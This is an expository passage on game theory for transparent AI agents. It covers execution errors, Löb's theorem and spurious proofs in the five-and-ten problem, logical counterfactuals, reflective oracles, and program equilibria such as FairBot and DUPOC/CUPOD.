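Selten used the term "agent normal form" for the device of treating one player's nodes as separate players. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he showed that at least one perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game whose players remember their own moves and everything they have learned.

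*Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) discusses a game that illustrates an odd side effect of this approach. Player I can choose between payoffs of 1 and 0 for both players, or let player II choose. Letting player II choose can be part of a perfect equilibrium, although player I would never do worse by choosing 1 herself, because player I may be less certain of her own future move than of player II's. This is strange for an ideal reasoner, but an AI agent with an unreliable connection might have good reason to delegate.

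### Errors that come together

It is reasonable to treat some faults as independent across nodes. If a random hardware fault flips one bit at node 1, Bob learns little about what will happen at node 3. But software faults often repeat. If Ann's interface has swapped the labels for "across" and "down", the same fault will reverse her move at node 3. Bob could not find this fault by rereading her program, because the program is correct.

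Let *c* be the chance that Ann slips at node 3, given that she slipped at node 1. Bob expects 3(1 − *c*) from going across, so he should go down if *c* is above 2/3, however rare the first slip was. In the centipede game, player 1's program specifies staying out and, at the last node, stopping. After player 1 goes in by mistake, player 2 should continue if the chance *c* of a second mistake is above 1/3. So the critics' case holds even if the program is rational, as long as the program doesn't reliably produce the moves it specifies.

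Game theorists can also apply trembles to whole strategies, so that a player occasionally follows the wrong plan from beginning to end. Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that the resulting concept, strategic-form perfect equilibrium, need not yield backward induction when a player moves more than once. For AI agents, such a tremble could represent a system that loads the wrong program.

Suppose Ann's system loads the wrong program four times in 1,000. In three of those cases the program goes across and then down, and in the fourth it goes across both times. If play reaches node 2, the chance that Ann will go down at node 3 is 3/4. Bob then expects only 0.75 from going across, so he goes down. Down is therefore the right move for Ann's intended program to specify at node 1. The equilibrium in which Ann stops because Bob would stop survives these trembles, however small they are, as long as their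 proportions stay the same, but it does not survive Selten's independent trembles. Which concept is appropriate depends on the engineering question of whether faults tend to affect single moves or whole programs.

Different players can also have the same fault, as copies of one program would. Battigalli considers independent beliefs about different opponents a useful benchmark, but doesn't claim that players should always hold them. He says the economists David Kreps and Garey Ramey make a "quite convincing" case for expecting opponents' moves to be correlated off the path.

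### When Bob's analysis is wrong

In models like Aumann's and Halpern's, players know all the logical consequences of what they know. If Bob knew Ann's code and its inputs, he would also know her moves. These models therefore rule out the case where Bob reads the right program but mispredicts what it will do.

*A Logic for Changing Beliefs with Applications to Reasoning About Choice* (Vilks, 1999) removes part of this idealisation by giving players a separate set of beliefs for each stage of their reasoning. At every stage, players accept all tautologies and draw the logical consequences of their current beliefs, but they become aware of what they believe only at the next stage. They also need not know how well the other players reason.

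Vilks applies this logic to a four-move centipede game. The players know the rules, the relevant preferences and each other's rationality. They also know that they know this, and know that they know that. Backward induction still does not follow. To predict that player 2 would stop at the last node, player 1 has to know that player 2 believes a statement of the form "A if and only if A". Player 2 does believe it, since it is a tautology, but player 1 may not know that. So backward induction can fail before anyone has made a surprising move, because players do not know each other's reasoning processes.

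It returns if both players have the same beliefs at every stage, which Vilks interprets as starting with the same beliefs and reasoning in exactly the same way. The players then need to know only the facts about the game and each other's rationality, not what the other knows. Vilks calls this assumption "a rather drastic simplification", but it is almost literally true of two copies of one program, at least until they receive different information.

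Agents that run different programs could get the missing knowledge by reading each other's code. Player 1 could verify that player 2's program accepts tautologies and draws the right conclusions from them. But this requires player 1 to understand the code, and Bob may not have understood Ann's.

If Bob wrongly predicted down at node 1, he may have used the same faulty analysis to predict across at node 3. Rereading the program won't help if he repeats the mistake. He could instead run a copy of Ann's program on the history in which she has gone across and it is her turn at node 3. If the copy goes across, and responds to the trial as it would to the real game, he need not rely on his analysis. Or if he finds that he misread a line that affects only node 1, his prediction for node 3 still stands. Without such a check, he has learned that his predictions about Ann are unreliable, and F4 can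 fail even though nobody has tampered with her program.

Small doubts about reasoning matter more in longer games. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* (2005) considers players who, when thinking about the best move at a later node, allow for a small chance that others will reach a different conclusion from the same analysis. In a long centipede game, this doubt overturns the prediction that players won't cooperate. The result does not depend on reputations or forward induction. It also applies to models of economies that last for a limited time, in which successive generations accept intrinsically worthless money.

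Readable code would reduce such doubts, but might not reduce them enough. If Bob predicts each step of Ann's reasoning with 99% reliability, and his errors are independent, he will get 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time.

### Can a predictable agent choose?

Baltag, Smets and Zvesper's theorem about stable belief in dynamic rationality assumes an open future, in which nobody knows at the start that a possible move will not happen. A player who can read the other's program seems to violate this assumption. If Bob knew for certain that Ann would go down at node 1, and she went across instead, the theorem's model would leave him with no possible worlds and no basis for any belief about node 3.

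However, reading code does not give Bob that kind of certainty. He can believe very firmly that Ann will go down while still regarding execution errors and replacement programs as possible, so the future is open in the required sense. But the theorem also requires Bob to keep believing that Ann will choose rationally from now on. He will if he considers an execution error the most plausible explanation of her move and expects no further error. If he instead thinks someone has installed a program that goes down at node 3, his belief is not stable and the theorem does not apply.

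One might still doubt whether an agent chooses anything if others can predict all its moves. Vilks examines a version of this problem with only one agent. Suppose Ann prefers one action to another, considers both possible, and knows that if she considers both possible, she will take the one she prefers. In a standard logic of belief, she can then deduce that she won't take the other action, which contradicts the assumption that she considers it possible.

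Vilks solves the problem by assigning each of Ann's beliefs to a time. At first, she considers both actions possible. One stage later, she knows that she will not take the worse action, and remembers that she had considered it possible. Choosing is then a process of narrowing several possible actions down to one.

On this view, Ann can choose even if Bob knows the result before she does, because her program compares the options and would have selected a different one if the payoffs had been different. A program that consists only of the instruction "go down" makes no such comparison, and is better described as a commitment by whoever installed it.

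### Knowing the move and knowing that it is rational

Suppose Ann's program goes across at node 1 and would go down at node 3. Bob has read the program, knows that it is running, and correctly predicts both moves, so he goes down at node 2 to get 1 rather than 0. F4 holds and Bob makes no mistake, but the players do not reach the backward-induction outcome, which would give them 3 each. Halpern's theorem does not apply, because it also requires common knowledge of rationality, and Ann's program would choose 0 over 3 at node 3.

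When players are opaque, Bob must assume Ann is rational to infer her move from her payoffs. If he can read her program, he can predict her move without that assumption. Likewise, an entrant that has read an incumbent's program can predict, without assuming the incumbent is rational, that it will fight entry. Readable programs therefore support backward induction only if they would choose rationally at every node, including nodes that play never reaches.

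Knowing that an agent would act rationally is not always enough to predict what it would do. If Ann reads Bob's program and verifies that it maximises his expected payoff, she still can't tell whether he would go across at node 2. She also has to find out what the program would lead him to believe about her final move after she had surprised him.

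## Reasoning about a move one can prove one will not make

To apply the credibility test to its own threat, an incumbent has to compare what it would get by fighting with what it would get by sharing. If it can reason about its own program, it may work out which one it will do before it has finished comparing them. It then has to ask what would follow from a move it knows it won't make.

If an agent is certain that it will not take an action, it cannot use ordinary probability theory to work out what would follow from taking it, because the calculation requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that relies on logical proofs does get an answer, but that answer can be absurd.

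### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay out whatever amount it takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of this form:

"If the agent takes $5, it gets *x*, and if the agent takes $10, it gets *y*."

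Here *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe.

A conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in mathematical logic. So if the agent does not take the $10, every sentence that begins "if the agent takes $10" is true, whatever comes next.

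Let *P* be the sentence "If the agent takes $5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes $10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. With enough time, the agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The agent can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only facts about the two programs.
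4. By Löb's theorem, *P* therefore has a proof.
5. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

The first three steps show only that *P* would be true if it had a proof. Löb's theorem supplies the proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let □*φ* be the arithmetical sentence that says that *φ* has a proof. The theorem is:

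If Peano arithmetic proves □*φ* → *φ*, then it proves *φ*.

By Löb's theorem, even a sound proof system can prove □*φ* → *φ* only for sentences *φ* that it can already prove. When *φ* is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof of *P* contains no mistake, so the agent cannot correct itself by thinking harder. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious because the reasoning is circular. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5.

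They admit that they slightly rigged the example by making $10 the default. An agent could instead look for any proof about what the two actions pay, and take the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the $10, since the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if its environment is a more complicated program with the same payoffs, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer, while the spurious proof hardly does. Levine lists as an open problem the related question of how much longer the proof of *φ* may have to be than the proof of □*φ* → *φ*.

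### A spurious proof in the entry game

An incumbent with a similar program can make the same error. Suppose fighting pays the incumbent −1 and sharing pays it 1. After entry, it looks for a proof of "if the incumbent fights, it gets *x*, and if it shares, it gets *y*", with *x* greater than *y*. It fights if it finds one and shares otherwise.

Let *P* be "if the incumbent fights, it gets −1, and if it shares, it gets −2". If *P* had a proof, the incumbent would fight and get −1. It would not share, so the claim about sharing would be vacuously true, and *P* would be true. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof, so an incumbent that searches long enough will fight.

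Given the payoffs in the tree, the threat to fight is not credible. Yet the incumbent has a valid proof of a sentence that seems to make fighting the better move, and an entrant that has read the incumbent's program should stay out. The credibility test requires "if the incumbent shared, it would get 1" to be true and "if the incumbent shared, it would get −2" to be false. But when the incumbent fights, it does not share, so both are true under the "if" of mathematical logic.

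### How this differs from a surprise

Player 2 in the centipede game has a similar problem after player 1 unexpectedly goes in. In both cases, the reasoner must evaluate a conditional whose "if" clause contradicts what it knew. A bad answer can also go uncorrected because it prevents the situation that would test it. In Stalnaker's example, Bob's plan to go down keeps Ann from going across, so nobody finds out whether his suspicion of her would have been right. Likewise, an agent that thinks the $10 pays nothing never takes it.

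Player 2 can give up a belief about player 1 and still have a consistent picture of the world. But the output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the program returns something else is like supposing that 7 is even. Halpern's selection function picks the closest state in which play reaches a node, but no consistent state contains the same program with a different output on that input. Demski and Garrabrant call such conditionals counterlogicals, and note that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover them.

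### Acting against a proof

One repair is to require the agent to take any action it proves it will not take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* calls this the chicken rule. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes defying a proof in this way as a form of diagonalisation, which means building a program that does the opposite of what a proof predicts.

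In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can easily prove that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, it could combine the two proofs into a proof that it does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so its proof system would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the system proves only truths and the agent checks thoroughly enough for proofs about its own action, the agent never finds the spurious proof that the $10 pays 0, and it takes the $10.

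The rule is dangerous if the proof system is faulty, because a false proof that the agent will not do something disastrous would make the agent do it. The rule also does not stop others from predicting the agent, since an entrant with more computing time than the incumbent can still prove what the incumbent will do. The rule helps only if the agent can prove what its actions lead to, but in many real decisions it has to generalise from experience instead.

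### Random exploration

Agents that learn from experience have a version of the same problem. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Levine explains that it treats these probabilities as prices and sets them so that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that an agent that relies on such prices can still keep taking the $5. Suppose a trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. The bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The bet makes the $10 look bad, so the agent takes the $5. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

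A little uncertainty about the action makes the conditional probability well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that would go right instead of left only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did so. That expectation is based on the damage rather than on anything about the path on the right. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to inferring the value of an action from the fact that the agent has chosen it.

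Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action at random with a small probability *ε* and cannot predict when it will do so. It learns from experience that the $10 pays more, and then takes the $5 only in a small fraction of rounds. This resembles Selten's trembling hand, except that the designer builds in the mistakes and the agent learns from them.

Exploration can be dangerous, because one bad action may be a disaster. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploring at each decision has about a 63% chance of exploring at least once in its first 1,000 decisions. Another problem is that an action may have different effects when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a matter of policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might not count against the agent,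 but it would not get the job if its code made it steal as a matter of policy.

The same thing happens to an incumbent facing a series of entrants who read its code. By exploring after entry, it learns that sharing yields 1 and fighting yields −1, the values subgame perfection uses. It does not learn that a program that reliably shares attracts entrants and so loses the payoff of 2 it would get if they stayed out. If its program deters every entrant, it learns nothing about either move unless some entrant explores too.

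### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that can answer certain questions even when no ordinary program can. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program *M* returns 1 greater than *p*?", where *M* may use the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

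This freedom prevents paradoxes. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, where either answer is acceptable.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be their expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability

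(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If action 1 is taking the $10, with a utility of 1, and action 0 is taking the $5, with a utility of ½, the probability is ¾ and the agent takes the $10.

Löb's theorem causes no trouble here because the agent does not look for proofs about its own action. But the agent still needs a utility for each possible action, so Fallenstein and colleagues assume a separate program that works out what would happen if that action replaced the agent's actual output. They do not derive this program from the agent's code.

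Agents of this kind provably play a Nash equilibrium, and for any Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. If the firms in the entry game choose whole strategies in advance, these equilibria include the one in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) removes this gap with agents that evaluate their actions after every possible history. It proves that such agents have strategies that are best responses to one another and remain optimal even after histories with zero probability, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect. In the entry game, the incumbent would share after entry, whether or not it had expected entry.

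No real computer has a reflective oracle. Programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely, but they cannot determine how close the approximation is. The players also have to share one oracle, which settles their beliefs about one another. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

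### Theories of logical counterfactuals

A more ambitious repair would be a general theory of what would follow if a program had a different output. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses a method from the study of causation that represents a situation as a set of equations. To suppose that an agent acts differently, one deletes the equation that determines its action and puts the new action into the other equations. This works even if the deleted equation left the agent no alternative. In the five-and-ten problem, setting the action to taking the $10 gives a payoff of 10.

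The modeller still has to decide what depends on the action. Suppose an entrant has predicted the incumbent's move by running a copy of its program. The prediction stays the same if we change only the incumbent's move, but it changes too if we change the program's output wherever it runs. The modeller has to specify in the equations which change is meant, since the programs alone do not determine this. Demski and Garrabrant find it especially unclear how to treat programs that are similar but not identical.

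*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) proposes provability as a framework for counterfactuals and uses Löb's theorem to get programs such as FairBot to cooperate.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and judge an action by what they would expect to happen if they learned they had taken it. They must give every action a positive probability, or they would again divide zero by zero. An agent that thinks another may run similar code treats its own move as evidence about the other's, so it may cooperate with a twin in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. According to the paper, every solution concept rests on an assumption about what would happen if a player deviated. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' strategies would stay the same.

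Löb's theorem is also a problem for the models of knowledge in earlier sections. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics become inconsistent if agents can form sentences that refer to their own knowledge. One is S5, the logic of partition models like Aumann's. In S5, "if the agent knows *φ*, then *φ* is true" holds for every sentence *φ*, and the agent knows that it does. If we read "provable" as "known" in Löb's theorem, every sentence follows, including false ones. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid this inconsistency.

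Logicians also continue to propose rules for conditionals with impossible "if" clauses, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). Such a logic could stop "if the incumbent shared, it would get −2" from being automatically true, but showing that the incumbent would get 1 by sharing requires further assumptions about the game.

### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Some philosophers would object that the five-and-ten agent should not reason about which action it will take. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses several of them, including Isaac Levi, who held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that people cannot predict what they will choose while they are still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn likewise argued that a model of a decision should not include the agent's probabilities for its own acts. Without those probabilities, the agent never has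 to divide by a zero probability, and "if I take the $10" describes an open possibility.

For a program, this has to be a design requirement, because the program can analyse its own code. The chicken rule comes close to enforcing it. As long as the proof system is sound, the agent cannot prove that it will reject an action it is still considering.

Levi's claim applies only to the present choice. Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, says we can be quite sure we won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because a future decision is in effect the decision of a different agent. So player 1 in the centipede game can predict at the first node what she would do at the last, as backward induction requires. Similarly, Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that uses a model of itself to predict its later moves but chooses its current move by comparing the alternatives.

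*Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* (Bonanno, 2018) bases a model of games on this idea. As in Samet's model, each state specifies only the moves that players actually make. A player whose turn it is has beliefs about what would follow each available move, but not about which one she will choose. The model contains no beliefs at nodes that play does not reach, so it needs no belief revision policy.

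Bonanno proves that players reach the outcome of a Nash equilibrium if they are rational, have correct beliefs, have no doubt about what would follow each of their moves, and none of them moves more than once. An entrant that stays out because it is sure the incumbent would fight meets these conditions. Its belief is not false, because the model contains no fact about what the incumbent would have done.

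The backward-induction outcome also requires the first player to believe that whoever moves next would meet the same conditions and would believe the same about later players. The entrant must then expect the incumbent to respond rationally to entry by sharing, so it enters. Bonanno acknowledges that this justifies only the path of play, not the strategies, and that the framework gives no way to tell whether it has characterised subgame-perfect equilibrium.

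### Where subgame perfection can still be defined

Subgame perfection requires a value for every move at every node, with the other players' strategies held fixed. A theorist can calculate these values from the game tree. The repairs differ in whether the agents can also use them in their own reasoning.

| Repair | Where the value of an untaken move comes from | Can the agents apply subgame perfection? |
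|---|---|---|
| Acting against proofs | Proofs about payoffs | Yes, if they can prove what each move leads to |
| Random exploration | Experience of random moves | Only at nodes they reach, and for unpredictable moves |
| Reflective oracles | A program that the designer supplies | Yes, if they evaluate every history |
| Causal intervention | Equations that the modeller supplies | Yes, if the equations keep the other strategies fixed |
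| Treating one's own move as evidence | What the move would reveal | Not without a new definition, since the other strategies may vary |
| Bonanno's deliberation models | Beliefs at reached nodes only | No, though they can reach the same outcome |

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a fully satisfactory repair. Wyeth and colleagues obtain subgame perfection, but only with a shared oracle and a game that already specifies what follows each action. Causal modelling also starts from equations that someone else has written. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* relies on the agent's own predictions, but drops the assumption that other strategies stay fixed. It leaves aside functional decision theory, partly because that theory is hard to formalise in its setting. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a function that others may also compute.

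These difficulties need not affect every program. An incumbent that picks the larger of its two payoffs after entry will share, without proving anything about itself. Comparing the payoffs is enough because nobody moves afterwards and the entrant has already acted on its prediction. Before entry, the incumbent's payoff also depends on what the entrant concludes from reading its program, and the two payoffs at the incumbent's node do not include that effect.

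## Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other programs' source code before it outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own program.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which players cannot recognise one another as individuals but can read one another's code. He took the idea from Binmore, who had suggested studying games between players with the code numbers of their programs written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the general definition. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He allowed only programs without loops, to guarantee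 that every program produces a move.

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitment to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a player who makes a threat must commit to a conditional choice.

### Cooperating with exact copies

In Howard's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. They play only once, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium in moves.

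Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even without repetition, reputation or outside enforcement.

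The argument for defecting depends on holding the other player's move fixed. In a program game, a player who switches programs may change the other program's move, so the argument no longer applies.

The program has to compare another program's text with its own, so it seems to need a complete copy of itself inside it. Howard solved this by writing the program as a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the other text begins with the quoted passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. He calculated that if five copies of this program and five programs that always defect all played one another, each copy would score 13 points and each defector 9.

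One might object that two players with the same program are really one individual, so there is no game between them. Howard replies that the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the prisoner's dilemma and differ in every other way. One could even write two different programs, each of which recognises the other but not itself.

A more serious problem is that the equilibrium is brittle. Howard points out that someone could add a few spaces to the program and adjust the quoted text to match. The new version would cooperate with its own copies but defect against the original. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance.

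### Responding to behaviour instead of text

FairBot, from the 2014 paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate, even though each first needs a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can verify this conditional, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. Levine stresses that FairBots respond to each other's behaviour rather than the wording of each other's code.

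FairBot may search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that stops. DUPOC(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. Two copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. DUPOC also cooperates with many other programs, including some written in different programming languages, if it can prove within its limit that they will cooperate. It defects against cooperative programs whose code is too complex for it to analyse, which may include large neural networks.

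Simulation avoids the need for proofs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that action. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but every program in the chain has a chance *ε* of cooperating without a further simulation. With *ε* = 0.01, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

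A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2*ε*. This is less than the 2 from cooperating if *ε* is below one half. Oesterheld compares the original program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* why this doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *ε*, each simulation starts 2 − 2*ε* more on average. For small *ε* that is nearly two, so the process may never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to work out how many further rounds of simulation to run.

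### Which payoffs program equilibria can reach

Tennenholtz also characterised the payoffs that program equilibria can produce. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. For player *i*, this is

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *s*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected payoff, *s*ᵢ the player's own strategy and *s*₋ᵢ the strategies of the others, who may randomise independently. Tennenholtz's theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and every player gets at least their minimax value. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. They are familiar from repeated games, but this one applies to games that take place only once.

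To construct such an equilibrium, all the players submit the same program. It lists a target strategy for each player and the strategies the others would use to hold that player to their minimax value. If all the programs match, each plays its player's target strategy. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player, who then gets no more than the minimax value.

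In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax value is 1. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates three times out of four. Player 1 then averages ¾ × 2 = 1.5, and player 2 averages ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25. Both averages are above 1, so a program equilibrium can support this uneven result as well as full cooperation.

Tennenholtz's construction compares texts, so it is as brittle as the program that cooperates only with copies. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation-based programs with a shared source of randomness can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value. Without shared randomness, these programs cannot reach all of those payoffs, and it is not known exactly which equilibria are possible.

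In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which is the punisher's better move anyway. In other games, punishing can leave the punisher worse off. The folk theorem holds regardless of this loss because the program carries out the punishment automatically, and in equilibrium nobody triggers it.

In the entry game, for example, the entrant's minimax value is 0, because it can always stay out. The incumbent's is 1, because it can always share. Suppose the firms aim for the entrant to enter half the time and the incumbent to share after every entry. The entrant then averages 0.5 and the incumbent 1.5. If the entrant submits a different program, the incumbent's program fights entry, and the entrant gets at most 0. If the incumbent submits a different program, the entrant's program always enters, and the incumbent gets at most 1. So the firms can sustain a compromise that is not a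 Nash equilibrium of the original game, and they do it with a threat to fight, which fails Selten's test.

### The entry game played by programs

Suppose each firm can submit one of three programs. The entrant's options are:

- **Stay out**, whatever the incumbent's program is.
- **Enter**, whatever the incumbent's program is.
- **Check** the incumbent's program, and enter only if it would share.

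The incumbent's options are:

- **Share** after any entry.
- **Fight** after any entry.
- **Select**, which shares if the entrant's program is Enter and fights otherwise.

The table gives the entrant's payoff first, with the equilibria in bold.

| | Share | Fight | Select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 2 | **0, 2** | 0, 2 |
| Enter | **1, 1** | −1, −1 | **1, 1** |
| Check | 1, 1 | **0, 2** | 0, 2 |

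As in the original game, staying out is the entrant's best reply to Fight, and sharing is the incumbent's best reply to Enter. So in one equilibrium the threat that failed the credibility test now keeps the entrant out, and in another the entrant ignores it and the incumbent shares. Both would remain equilibria if more programs were allowed, because each firm already gets the most it can against the other's program.

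Reading the other program is not always an advantage. Check is the entrant's only program that takes account of the incumbent's code, and it stays out in the only equilibrium that includes it. Enter does better than Check against Select because it does not respond to threats.

The firms could end up at Enter and Fight, which is not an equilibrium, if each aims for the equilibrium it prefers. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that earlier work on program games focused on their Nash equilibria rather than on players' failure to coordinate on one.

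Subgame perfection does not exclude any of the four equilibria. The incumbent's node begins a subgame in the original game, but in the program game the firms choose their programs simultaneously and make no later choices. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every program equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium. The players can submit programs that ignore each other and make the equilibrium moves. The pairs (Stay out, Fight) and (Enter, Share) arise this way, so the threat to fight would return even if neither program could read the other.

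But transparency gives the incumbent a better reason to make the threat. In the original game, planning to fight never gives the incumbent more than planning to share and sometimes gives it less, which is enough to reject the threat without using subgames. In the program game, Fight gives the incumbent 2 against Check, while Share gives it only 1, so this argument no longer rules out Fight.

That leaves Nash equilibrium as the only test, and its assumptions are also demanding. Critch and colleagues point out that, in a game played once, each player needs some way to know what the others will do. They argue that players who have one could often use it to reveal their programs too, which would make better outcomes possible.

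### Surprises in proof-based games

Even if we know both programs, it can be hard to predict what they will do. CUPOD(*k*), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the reverse of DUPOC(*k*). It defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates. CUPOD seems friendlier because it never defects against a cooperator and may cooperate with a defector, which DUPOC never does.

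Critch and colleagues prove that for large *k* two CUPODs defect against each other, whereas two DUPOCs cooperate. The CUPOD result is counterintuitive, because neither program will defect until it has proved that the other will. The argument that produces cooperation between FairBots also works for defection. If there were a proof that both CUPODs defect, both would find it and defect, so by a bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% thought that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

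The outcome also depends on the proof-length limit *k*. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates because no proof of the other program's defection fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

The same reasoning gives an odd result in the entry game. Suppose the entrant's program enters unless it finds a proof that the incumbent would fight, and the incumbent's program shares unless it finds a proof that the entrant would stay out. Both programs seem to favour entry and sharing, but if there were a short proof that the incumbent would fight and the entrant would stay out, each would find it and act as the proof describes. So with large enough search limits, such a proof exists and the entrant stays out.

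If the defaults are reversed, the entrant's program stays out unless it finds a proof that the incumbent would share, and the incumbent's program fights unless it finds a proof that the entrant would enter. By the same argument, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares.

Neither pair is an equilibrium, because a firm whose program relies on proof about the other can lose to one whose program acts unconditionally. In the first case, the entrant would gain by submitting Enter, because the incumbent's program would find no proof that the entrant stays out and would therefore share. In the second, the incumbent would gain by submitting Fight, because the entrant's program would find no proof that the incumbent shares and would therefore stay out.

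Duclaux and colleagues have formalised proof-based program games in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents over about two months. It settles what DUPOC and CUPOD do against each other, which Critch and colleagues had left as a conjecture. In the formalisation's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. CUPOD is the mirror image of DUPOC, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

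The formalisation also corrects an error. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They say that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program if its search is long enough. If DIMCID found a proof of the conditional, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the conditional would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The spurious proof that makes an incumbent fight arises in the same way.

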